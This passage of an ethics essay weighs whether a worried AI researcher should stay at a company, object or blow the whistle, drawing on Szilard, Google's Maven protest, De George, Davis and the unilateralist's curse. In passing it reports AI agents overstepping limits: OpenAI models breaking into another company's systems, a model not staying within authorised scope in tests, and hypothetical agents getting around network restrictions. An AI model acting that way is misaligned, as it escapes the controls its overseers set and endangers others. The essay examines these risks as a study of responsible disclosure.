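Leo Szilard, one of Franck's six colleagues, organised a petition to President Truman in July, and about 70 scientists signed the final version. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had made the terms of surrender public and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, where General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it up until 1 August. Truman apparently did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

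The scientists failed, perhaps because of their circumstances rather than their arguments. Their petition is dated 17 July, the day after the first test of the bomb, so the government already had what it needed from them. They couldn't resign publicly because the whole project was secret. They also disagreed among themselves. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that month, 46% chose a "military demonstration" in Japan before full use of the weapon, an answer officials could interpret almost as they liked. After the war, many of the same people campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, and historians generally give them some of the credit for the law Congress passed in 1946.

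R has the same timing problem as Szilard. By month three the company will have the finished product, and R's objections will be much easier to ignore.

Google's staff had more success in 2018, at least for a while. Google had a contract with the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In early June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Within a week Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

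Staff pressure almost certainly caused the decision about the contract. Google had defended the work until employees objected, and the executive who announced the decision reportedly called the backlash terrible for the company. But Google gave up little money at the time. Management had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, although leaked emails suggested it could lead to far more. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors.

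In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the promise about weapons that its staff had won less than seven years earlier, and its executives wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI. In 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a new letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

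The largest show of staff power at a frontier developer was aimed at reinstating a chief executive, not at delaying a product. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that owned OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. 80,000 Hours recounts that most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and that several days of fierce negotiation followed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of staff eventually signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Altman was reinstated within a week of his dismissal.

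The staff's threat to leave very probably made the difference. It was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. But investors were pressing for the same outcome, and many signatories stood to lose money, since the company had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Transformer names four employees known for their concern about safety who appear not to have signed the letter, though one of them, Jan Leike, also called on the board to resign. All four had left by the following May, though this does not show that the letter drove them out.

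Staff who can get a chief executive reinstated could presumably also stop a launch if they agreed to do it. But people who partly own a company agree more readily on protecting it than on a delay that would cost it six months of sales.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 drew more than 1,200 signatures from several companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. The letter didn't ask any company to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Andrew Trask's rough estimates, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

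It is doubtful whether this letter put any pressure on the companies, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed it, and both companies endorsed it. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, and Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

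Even so, many people signed the letter anonymously. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, counts 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134. Some may only have wanted to avoid abuse online. But if nearly a quarter hid their names on a letter their bosses supported, R should expect few colleagues to publicly sign a demand their bosses oppose.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the wording clause by clause. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares replied that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the bridge's effect on commuting. Mowshowitz also thought the letter understated the danger, but believed that blunter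 wording would have lost it important signatures. R would face the same choice in drafting a petition, since a hundred people might sign a statement that safety matters while only eight might sign a request for six months.

In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to join in "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier". The phrase they shared with the employees suggests that the employees had at least influenced how politicians talked. However, the lawmakers also called the models' recent behaviour alarming, and that behaviour would have worried them even without a letter from staff.

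OpenAI's treatment of its GPT-6.1 Astra model comes closest to what R wants. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Employees presumably designed and ran those tests, so they influenced the decision by doing their jobs well. It is unclear whether anyone also had to campaign for that decision. OpenAI's managers had recently seen their own models attack another company, so they had more reason than R's managers have to take a bad result seriously.

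These cases are too few and too different to give R a success rate. Staff tended to win when the company still needed them and either giving way required little sacrifice or the managers already partly agreed. R's company needs R only until month three, and the delay is expensive. One guess, which the cases don't rule out, is that R has a one in ten chance alone and a one in four chance with twenty colleagues. One in six lies between these figures, so the case for staying may depend on whether R can organise other people.

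### The case for working inside

80,000 Hours has long told people who worry about AI that some jobs at frontier developers are worth taking. In advice it revised in 2024, it gives mostly practical reasons: safety researchers inside the companies have stronger models, more computing power and better information than outsiders, and a responsible company at the frontier can test for dangers and warn others credibly. But it advises against most other jobs at these companies, including capability research, unless the applicant is confident that the company is a force for good. It also says that hoping to change a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job.

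This advice gives R little support, since R does capability research and hopes to change a decision. R's best reply is that R already has the job. R has earned the managers' trust and learned the method, and a newcomer would need a long time to do either.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more personal case in November 2025, when he left the charitable funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help decide what character the company should give its model, Claude. He joined even though he thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future, and said that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

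Yet he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because it was unusually likely to do things that only a frontier developer can do well, such as sharing evidence that its own models are dangerous. He added that this didn't settle the question, because one person's work can do good even in an organisation that does harm overall.

Carlsmith also wrote that, as a first approximation, anyone who joins an organisation strengthens whatever it is already doing, so an employee needs a specific reason to expect their own work to push in a better direction. Carlsmith's reason was the nature of his job. R's daily work, however, brings the product closer to launch, and only R's objection works against that. Carlsmith was also wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost, and six months of lost sales is that kind of cost.

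Other critics doubt that insiders can achieve much at some companies. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, an online essay, argued that OpenAI's structure and culture left insiders little chance of improving things. It allowed that a few people might succeed if they had an explicit plan and could work with the leaders without losing their own sense of right and wrong. The person who ran the job board agreed, in the discussion of the essay, that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness". OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra counts somewhat against the essay's pessimism, but the essay is right that someone without a plan will probably change nothing.

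### Coming to think like the company

A researcher who stays long enough may stop wanting to object. R has lunch every day with people who expect the launch to go well, and a worry that nobody else mentions starts to feel eccentric. Zarkesh noticed the effect on his own thinking only after he left Anthropic. 80,000 Hours warns that although most staff sincerely believe what they say about their company's good work, they work there partly because they believe it.

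Carlsmith accepted this danger and thought it helped that he had already published his main opinions. He did not promise to keep them, since his new colleagues might have good arguments. That seems fair. R knows less about the monitoring system than the people who built it, and might rightly move from 5% to 2% after working with them for a month.

An outside adviser could help R tell whether a change in R's estimate reflects new evidence or only drift. R would write down the estimate with its date and reasons, then explain every later change to someone who has no stake in the company. A new test could be a good reason for a lower figure, but if R could say only that the old figure had come to seem exaggerated, the adviser should ask more questions. Confidentiality limits such conversations, but the adviser can judge whether R has any reason at all without hearing technical secrets. It would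 help to choose someone who tends to disagree with R, because people who are frightened of AI influence one another too, and R could drift towards 10% among them.

### Equity as a conflict of interest

The strength of the incentive that R's shares create to agree with the managers depends on the details. Suppose the unvested shares are worth $2 million and the six-month delay would lower their value by 5%, or $100,000. If objecting has a one in six chance of securing the delay, it costs R about $17,000 on average. If it also carries a 2% chance that the company dismisses R before month four, that adds an average of $40,000, because R would lose all the shares. On these invented figures, the vesting date puts more pressure on R than the share price does. For a founder with a huge holding and the power to decide the launch, the share price would matter more.

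In the online discussion of Carlsmith's move, an Anthropic employee wrote that the value of the company's shares hardly affected decisions at work, and that colleagues and the comfort of a stable, high-status job influenced them more. The employee is probably right, and so is the person who replied that people don't notice everything that affects them.

Declining the equity would remove this conflict. Carlsmith considered doing so but accepted the shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his family and his freedom to choose later work. He said he might give them up if his view changed. He also raised the possibility of a company paying its staff, or at least its safety staff, in cash without reducing their total pay. That would be better than expecting worried employees to accept a large pay cut, which would lead some good people to choose capability research for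 the money. However, R's company is unlikely to change its pay system before month three.

Employees who pledge their equity to charity may still want to protect the share price. According to one Anthropic employee, the company matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. Someone with $2 million in shares could pledge half, and charities would receive $4 million if the company also paid its part in shares. A 5% fall in the price would then cost the charities $200,000. A generous person may mind that as much as a private loss, and will find it easier to justify protecting the share price when the money is going to charity.

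A researcher who argues for a delay is more persuasive inside the company if she holds shares, because she can tell colleagues that the delay will cost her money too. Outsiders can't easily tell whether her position serves her financial interest, so a researcher who intends to speak in public does better to hold none.

### Lending the company a good name

A worried researcher who stays also makes the company look safer, because recruits and politicians may reason that the product can't be very dangerous if such a person still works there. Carlsmith dealt with this by publicly stating the limits of his endorsement. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people, and that he would not feel bound to defend the company. Before joining, he had agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval to publish anything about his work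 there, but could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke only for himself.

Public dissent of this kind corrects the false impression without requiring anyone to resign. But few engineers could negotiate the same terms, and staff may not trust a general assurance that they can speak. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising concerns.

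A company can also tolerate dissent without acting on it. Hirschman gave the example of Lyndon Johnson's government, which included a few known doubters about the Vietnam War. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, by saying, "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." This arrangement let the doubters feel that they had done their duty and let their colleagues feel that they had heard the other side. Because everyone knew what Moyers would say, they could easily discount it. R should therefore check whether R's objections change what the managers decide. If the managers politely record an objection but let several launches go ahead unchanged, they are probably discounting R's views too.

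### The lesser evil and the moving line

R stays because R believes a launch with a worried engineer is bad but a launch without one would be worse. The political theorist Hannah Arendt distrusted this kind of reasoning. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she discussed Germans who kept their posts under the Nazis and later said they had stayed to prevent something worse. She wrote that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." She also thought that such governments used the argument deliberately, to get officials used to accepting evil one step at a time.

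R's employer is not a murderous state, and R can resign without fearing for R's life. Building a useful product with a 5% risk of disaster is a far smaller wrong, if it is a wrong at all. Her point about forgetting still applies, because a year after the launch, R may remember winning closer monitoring but forget having thought the launch unjustified.

Hirschman also noticed that someone who stays to prevent the worst finds it harder to leave as the organisation deteriorates, because there is more to prevent. Each increase in risk may also look small. If R accepts a 5% risk this year and one more percentage point at each later launch, after five more launches R will be working on a product with a 10% risk, which R would have refused at the start.

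The usual remedy is to decide in advance what would make one leave. 80,000 Hours advises people at frontier developers to be financially and psychologically ready to quit, and Carlsmith said he would have a strong reason to leave if he found he couldn't write as he wanted. Conditions about the AI itself are harder to set. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has said he could not name a level of capability at which he would stop. He would consider the safeguards, whether the model seemed malign and, in doubtful cases, what a pause would accomplish.

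R can avoid much of this difficulty by writing conditions about the company's conduct that name a date and an event anyone could check. A condition like "I will leave if it gets too dangerous" is useless, because R will have to judge the danger under the same pressures as before. R might instead write, "If the managers have not agreed to the delay or the limited launch by the end of month two, I will stop preparing the method for release." R would give a copy to the outside adviser and agree to change the condition only in response to new evidence about the risk, not a new argument about how much the project needs R.

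R may draw the line in the wrong place, or something may happen that nobody foresaw. So if the line is crossed, R could spend a week reviewing the decision with the adviser, then act as planned unless the review turns up something new. R must also decide whether to tell the managers where the line is. If they know, they may do just enough to avoid crossing it, which here means agreeing to one of R's two requests.

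R should rely less on conditions that only the company can keep. When Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders reportedly got a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, but eleven years later Google dropped its own general promise about weapons. Franck's condition on joining the bomb project entitled him only to a hearing. R's own condition is more useful than either of these, provided that R checks it while the company still needs R. If R waits until month five, the product will be on sale and the shares will have vested.

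## Confidentiality, loyalty and when disclosure is justified

Suppose R has objected, and the managers have listened but kept the launch date. R could now take the objection to someone outside the company. But R signed a confidentiality agreement on joining, and colleagues have since spoken freely in front of R. R needs a reason strong enough to justify breaking that agreement and letting those colleagues down.

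### What R owes the company and its staff

R owes the company confidentiality mainly because R promised to keep its information private. The company relied on that promise when it let R see its code, test results and plans. A promise still binds when breaking it would do slightly more good. If R leaked the launch date because customers would find it useful, R would wrong the company even if nobody lost much.

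Some promises have unwritten limits. If a friend makes you promise to keep a secret and then tells you that he drives the school bus drunk, you may tell the school. The chance that he crashes on any given morning may well be below 5%, so harm doesn't have to be certain to justify disclosure.

Even doctors' duty of confidentiality has such a limit. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. R's company has a weaker claim to R's silence than a patient has to a doctor's, because the company needs secrecy mostly to stay ahead of competitors, while patients need it to get treatment at all.

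R also owes colleagues confidentiality. Engineers admit mistakes in a review meeting because they expect the admission to stay private. If R quotes one of them to a newspaper, the others will say less next time, and managers may restrict who sees the test results. Anthropic's full risk report had a list of 200 readers. A company that feared leaks might cut such a list to 20, leaving fewer people who could spot an error.

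R owes it to the public, more than to the company, to keep dangerous technical details secret. R's notes may describe how an agent got past a network restriction, and a criminal could use them to attack the hospitals R is worried about. R would still have this duty if the company behaved so badly that R no longer owed it any confidentiality. The philosopher Candice Delmas takes a similar view of leaks of state secrets, which she thinks are presumptively wrong but can be justified when they expose serious government wrongdoing.

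### Whether employees owe a company loyalty

Loyalty would require more of R than keeping a promise. A loyal employee gives the company the benefit of the doubt and cares if it is harmed, which no contract can require.

The philosopher Ronald Duska denied that employees owe companies loyalty. According to *Loyalty in business?* (2002), he argued that people owe loyalty only where a relationship calls on them to make sacrifices and expect nothing back, and that working for a company is not such a relationship. Parents get up at night for a sick child without expecting anything in return, but R works late for a salary and shares, and the company would probably let R go if R stopped being useful.

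If Duska is right, a whistleblower faces no conflict of loyalties. A textbook summary from Oxford University Press describes the remaining conflict as between what whistleblowers owe society and what they owe themselves, since they can expect reprisals. But R's promise would still hold, because people can make binding promises to organisations they feel nothing for.

Both of Duska's premises are doubtful. Professional footballers can be loyal to their team even though it pays them. R's colleagues may also have done things that no contract required, such as giving up a weekend to fix R's mistake, and R can owe them loyalty even if R owes the shareholders none. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Ewin suggests that such ties are valuable because loyalty can allow people to trust each other. Ewin adds that loyalty isn't always a virtue, so managers shouldn't seek whatever loyalty they can get.

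Robert Larmer, another philosopher, thinks whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty. A loyal friend would take the car keys from someone who is drunk, and R might likewise be doing the company a service by preventing a disaster that would ruin it. This argument is less convincing when the disaster is unlikely. On R's own figures, the planned launch had a 95% chance of going well, in which case the company would have lost six months of sales for nothing.

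None of these replies proves that R owes the company loyalty, because that claim still needs a positive argument. R does owe loyalty to particular colleagues, and owes the company a fair hearing before accusing it. Neither duty is strong enough to rule out telling outsiders about a serious danger.

### Choosing whom to tell

Boot (2022) observes in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that people often think whistleblowing requires justification, which implies that it is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. How much justification R needs depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

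R needs only an honest worry to report to a manager or the safety group, because doing so breaks no confidence. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as someone who passes on information to an internal or external party they are not authorised to contact. By that definition, R could blow the whistle by emailing a director, even though the information would stay inside the company. R would need little more justification for this than for telling a manager, because the directors are entitled to know what the company is doing.

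A regulator can often demand documents, hear the company's side and keep business secrets while it investigates. These are good reasons to prefer a regulator to a newspaper. But officials may lack the expertise to interpret R's tests, or the power to stop a launch that breaks no law.

An external evaluator is more likely to understand the tests and may already have access to the model. If the company's contract allows staff to speak to the evaluator, R can raise the concern without breaking any promise. But the evaluator can't order a delay, and it may hesitate to offend a company that pays it and controls its access.

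Going to the press can reach everybody, including the hospitals, and can put pressure on officials who do nothing. It is also the hardest choice to reverse. Journalists may be unable to judge whether R's 5% figure is sensible, and they have commercial reasons to prefer a frightening story to a careful one.

The political theorists Emanuela Ceva and Dorota Mokrosinska argue in *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media* (2022) that the press is the right recipient of such disclosures only when it happens to be better placed than others to get a failure corrected. The other possible recipients they name are public authorities, civil society organisations and activists. They reject the common view that journalists are the natural choice because they act for the public, pointing out that the public never authorised newspapers to represent it and that most newspapers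 are businesses free to follow their own interests. R should therefore ask who can do something about the launch, and several others may be better able to do so than a reporter.

### De George's conditions

The best-known test for going public comes from the business ethicist Richard De George, who discussed it in connection with the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes a version addressed to engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public about a product's safety if:

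1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. when their immediate superiors did not satisfy them, they exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

An engineer has a duty to go public only if, in addition:

4. the engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the engineer is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
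5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The requirements for permissible disclosure protect the company from careless accusations and give it a chance to fix the problem. Disclosure becomes a duty only when further requirements are met, so that engineers don't have to ruin their careers for a warning nobody will believe.

TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a lesson for engineering students, gives a less strict version. Whistleblowers need to go through internal procedures only as far as is reasonable, given the danger to others and their own safety. They also need only good reason to believe that speaking out will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice. The looser requirement on internal procedures matters a great deal to R, who may not have time to wait for the board.

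If R's managers, safety group and board have all rejected the delay, De George would probably permit R to go public, provided a 5% chance of disaster counts as serious harm. He would not require it, because R's records might not persuade an impartial observer that the chance is 5% when a competent colleague says 0.5%, and R has no strong evidence that a news story would delay the launch.

### Davis on complicity

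Michael Davis thought the standard theory did not fit the facts about real whistleblowers. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he tested his alternative on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. The night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and other engineers warned that cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

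Boisjoly then testified before the presidential commission that investigated the accident. People often hold him up as a model whistleblower, but his testimony came too late to prevent the harm. De George's conditions make it hard to explain why he had any duty to testify.

Davis found three puzzles of this kind. Whistleblowers usually make far greater sacrifices than morality normally demands of people who help strangers. Many reveal wrongs that involve no serious physical harm. And they seldom prevent the harm they reveal. *Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?* (2020) reports similar evidence from a book by Kate Kenny, which shows how hard it has been for insiders in international finance to bring about any effective change.

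Davis answered that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal", and that their duty comes from this involvement. His theory applies to people who learn something through voluntary work for a legitimate organisation. They must reveal it if they justifiably and correctly believe that the organisation is doing a serious moral wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak. They can tell the public directly or tell someone suitable to act on its behalf. The theory gives Boisjoly a reason to testify even if doing so would save no one, because his silence could have helped his employer mislead the investigators.

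Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misread both the theory and the cases. Boisjoly's evidence, for example, could help prevent the next accident. That is a fair point about Boisjoly, but someone who helped build a dangerous thing still seems to have a special reason to warn people about it.

R did help to build it, so under Davis's theory R has a duty to speak if launching at a 5% risk is a serious wrong, even if speaking is unlikely to change anything. But the theory also requires R's beliefs to be true, and R can't find out before month three whether R's estimate or the colleague's is correct. If the colleague's 0.5% is correct, the launch may not be wrong at all, and R would have no duty to speak.

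The theory also offers little guidance to a researcher on another team who read R's memorandum but contributed nothing to the product. That researcher might have equally good evidence and no shares at stake, so it would be strange if they had no reason to speak out.

### Ceva and Bocchiola on accountability

De George and Davis both treat whistleblowing as an individual's response to an organisation that has gone badly wrong. Ceva and Bocchiola (2018), in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argue that such individual dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty, and that whistleblowing becomes a duty when people understand it as part of how an organisation holds its members to account.

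In a later article, Ceva and Mokrosinska explain the reasoning. An institution gives each office certain powers for certain purposes, and every member's work depends on the others using their powers properly. Each member therefore has a duty, which they call office accountability, to stay within those purposes. When something fails, members also have a duty to hold one another to account for it and to help put it right. In their example, a scholar who suspects a colleague of plagiarism may demand an explanation, and the colleague owes one, because they belong to the same institution and its value depends on honest work.

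Bocchiola and Ceva, in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, say that an institution's own members should be primarily responsible for overseeing it. On this account, raising the alarm should be as ordinary as an accountant asking about a missing receipt. R needn't wait until the danger is grave or everything else has failed. R should ask the executives why they consider a 5% risk acceptable, and they owe R reasons, not just confirmation that they received the memorandum.

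It is harder to say when R should take concerns outside the company. If the executives follow the company's published safety rules and answer R honestly, there may be no institutional failure to report, even if R still thinks they are wrong. If they loosen those rules to meet the launch date, or keep a failed test from the board, they have failed in their duties even if the true risk is 0.5%.

The theory was developed mainly for public institutions, whose officials get their powers from the public. A company writes many of its own rules, and its executives could follow weak rules while endangering people. A benefit corporation's public purpose gives its staff only a slightly firmer standard to appeal to.

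*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* raises two further objections to a related account by Ceva and another colleague. The first is that whistleblowing disclosures should remain a last resort, and the second is that people in a hierarchy don't all have the same power to resist a bad practice. The second objection is clearly right about R's company, where the head of the safety group has more to answer for than R. The first is less of a problem if questions inside the company are routine and disclosures outside it are rare. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) leave room for such a division in *Theories of whistleblowing*, where they suggest using last-resort and duty-based views together.

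### Where the theories disagree about R

Suppose every internal body has rejected the delay, the executives have explained themselves honestly, and R thinks a disclosure has a one in ten chance of postponing the launch. De George permits R to go public but does not require it. Davis requires R to speak if the launch really is a serious wrong. On Ceva and Bocchiola's view, R has no clear duty to disclose outside the company, because its members have accounted for what they are doing.

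If R had only seen the test results and never worked on the method, De George's verdict would stay the same, but R would no longer have the duty Davis describes. Ceva and Bocchiola would still expect R to ask questions, since any member who comes across a failure has a reason to raise it.

The theories come closest to agreeing if a manager deletes a failed test from the report to the board. R would then have a document to show and a clear wrong to describe. The directors would be the obvious people to tell, because they may not know that someone has misled them. De George would still require strong evidence that going public would work before R had a duty to do it, but R may not need to go public.

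Davis is right that R's part in the product gives R a stronger reason to speak than an onlooker has. But a duty to accept dismissal for a disclosure that will achieve nothing is too demanding. The duty is more reasonable if R can meet it by telling a regulator in confidence, which Davis's theory allows because a regulator can act on the public's behalf.

### Why AI is a hard case

De George's conditions apply to harm that a product *will* do, and one of them requires strong evidence that publicity will prevent that harm. R thinks there is a 95% chance that no disaster will happen. Nobody can have strong evidence that a disclosure will prevent something that probably wouldn't have happened anyway, so on a literal reading engineers never have a duty to warn about an unlikely catastrophe. A better condition would require that the disclosure be likely enough to reduce the risk by a worthwhile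 amount. With a one in ten chance of winning the delay, R's disclosure would cut the risk by an expected 0.3 percentage points.

The requirement for convincing evidence needs a similar change. R can't document the 5% because it is a judgement. But suppose R ran the three-day test and the agents tried to get around a restriction in 12 of 100 runs (an invented result). An impartial observer could check that figure and decide how worrying it is. R should base the disclosure on the test and offer the 5% only as an opinion.

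R will also find it hard to prove the warning right. If the product launches and nothing happens, the managers will say that R panicked, even though R had estimated that nothing would probably go wrong. After several warnings that aren't followed by harm, people may start to ignore them, which is another reason to describe the evidence rather than predict a disaster.

The launch may be legal. A regulator can act on a report of a forged safety certificate, but R may be reporting a judgement that the law leaves to the company. R can check whether the company has kept its own promises. If it has promised, as OpenAI has, not to deploy a model above a certain level of risk, and its own tests show a higher risk, R can report a broken promise. If the company has kept every promise, R can still tell officials or legislators, without revealing much about the product, that the rules allow a danger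 they may not have considered.

Some of R's evidence could help attackers. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes imaginary scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. R's logs are less dangerous than that, but they may contain working instructions for breaking into a network. R can usually report how often the agents got past the restriction without revealing how they did it. A sceptic may then refuse to believe R, but an evaluator with access to the model could repeat the test, so R would not have to give the logs to anyone.

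Finally, the internal process may take longer than R has. Suppose the manager takes two weeks to reply, the safety group four and the board six. Approaching them in turn would take twelve of the thirteen weeks before launch, and no regulator can do much in the week left. R should send the memorandum to the manager and the safety group on the same day and ask for a final answer, from the board if necessary, by the end of the second month. If the company misses that date, R has done enough to satisfy TU Delft's version of De George's conditions, though perhaps not the stricter version.

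### The unilateralist's curse

R is not the only person who could disclose. Suppose ten insiders have seen the test, that disclosing it to the press would in fact do more harm than good, and that each of them has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging otherwise. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. So there is a 65% chance that at least one of them discloses, although each person is 90% reliable. In general, if *N* people each have a chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one acts on it is

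1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The chance that somebody discloses grows quickly with the size of the group. If all 200 people who worked on the product knew about the test, and each had a 1% chance of making the mistake, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one of them would disclose.

This is the unilateralist's curse, which also gave R a reason to doubt the 5%. Bostrom and colleagues stress that it can arise when people make random errors and can each act alone, even if no one is selfish or biased.

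One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples comes from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat, who later supported an oath for scientists, realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Other scientists may have had the same idea and kept quiet. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether he was wrong to speak.

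They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. The simplest way is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning. Where that fails, each person can ask what they would believe if they knew they were the most alarmed person in the group. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if the benefit looks larger than about half the typical error in their estimates. With four people, the benefit should look at least as large as the typical error.

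People can also keep their opinion but let the group decide whether to act on it. They might take a vote, obey existing rules, or, if they can't hold a vote, imagine how one would go. R could imagine a vote without telling anyone. But a vote among current staff would leave out the hospitals and those who had already resigned because they thought the work too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the vote to people who can act may skew it, and that there is a moral case for including everyone the decision affects.

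The strongest objection to the principle is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with the same access presumably thought the papers should stay secret, so if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, cites their admission that history doesn't clearly support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the unilateral acts that went well and forget those that went badly. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders.

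More importantly for R, they accept that the principle makes things worse in a group that already discourages people from acting alone. R's company probably is such a group, because its staff have contracts, shares and friends to lose. If fear stops four out of five people who favour disclosure from going through with it, each of the ten insiders' chance of disclosing wrongly falls from 10% to 2%, and the chance that at least one of them does falls from 65% to about 18%. The same fear would suppress disclosures that ought to happen. The ten may not be independent either, because colleagues who spend time together tend to make the same mistakes. If they all always agreed, the chance of a mistaken disclosure would be 10%, the same as for one person.

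R also needs to be much more confident before going to the press than before going to a regulator, because a newspaper story is hard to undo, whereas a regulator can investigate and decide that R was wrong. If a regulator acts on only one in five mistaken reports, the 65% chance of a mistaken disclosure becomes a 13% chance of a mistaken intervention. Consulting widely is also less necessary before a confidential report than before a public one.

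### When everyone waits for someone else

If disclosure is right, each of the ten insiders may assume that another will do it, so that nobody does. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. If five listeners each had an independent 31% chance of helping, there would be a 16% chance that nobody helped, which is no better than the 15% chance with a single listener.

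People in a company have better excuses for waiting than people listening over an intercom. An engineer may assume that the safety group has seen the test, and the safety group may assume that the executives have told the board. Everyone sees that the others look calm. In a doctoral thesis on bystanders and whistleblowers, MacCarthy examines how pressures in an organisation and the wider culture can encourage silence.

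R can guard against both silence and rash disclosure by talking to the other insiders who have already seen the test. R should ask each of them whether they have reported it, to whom, and what happened. If nobody has, they can choose one person to report it by a fixed date, and R should do it if no one else will. R should also ask what they think of disclosing it outside the company. If eight of the nine oppose even a confidential report to a regulator, R should find out why, and whether any of them would still oppose it if they held no shares. R should not treat their answers as a veto, because the people most at risk don't work at the company.

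### How much to disclose

R can fit the necessary information on a page. The page should state that agents tried to get around a restriction in 12 of 100 three-day runs. It should also say when R told the managers about this and what they replied. It should give R's estimate of 5%, the colleague's estimate of 0.5% and the main reason they differ. If R omits the lower estimate and a regulator later discovers it, the regulator will wonder what else R left out. R should also mention the unvested shares.

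The page should leave out the method, the code and any description of how an agent got past a control. It should also omit commercial plans other than the launch date, and the names of colleagues, except any who hid evidence. R shouldn't copy a folder of company documents just in case. The regulator can ask the company for anything else it needs, and will know what to ask for if the page describes the test precisely.

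R should give this page to the managers and the safety group first, and to the board if they don't act. If the board refuses or misses the deadline, R is justified in giving the same page to a regulator, or to an evaluator if no regulator has the power or knowledge to respond. R probably has a duty to do so if the report can be confidential and has a real chance of changing something, because R helped to create the danger and the public can't discover it alone. The duty is weaker if R would very likely lose the job for a report that nobody would read.

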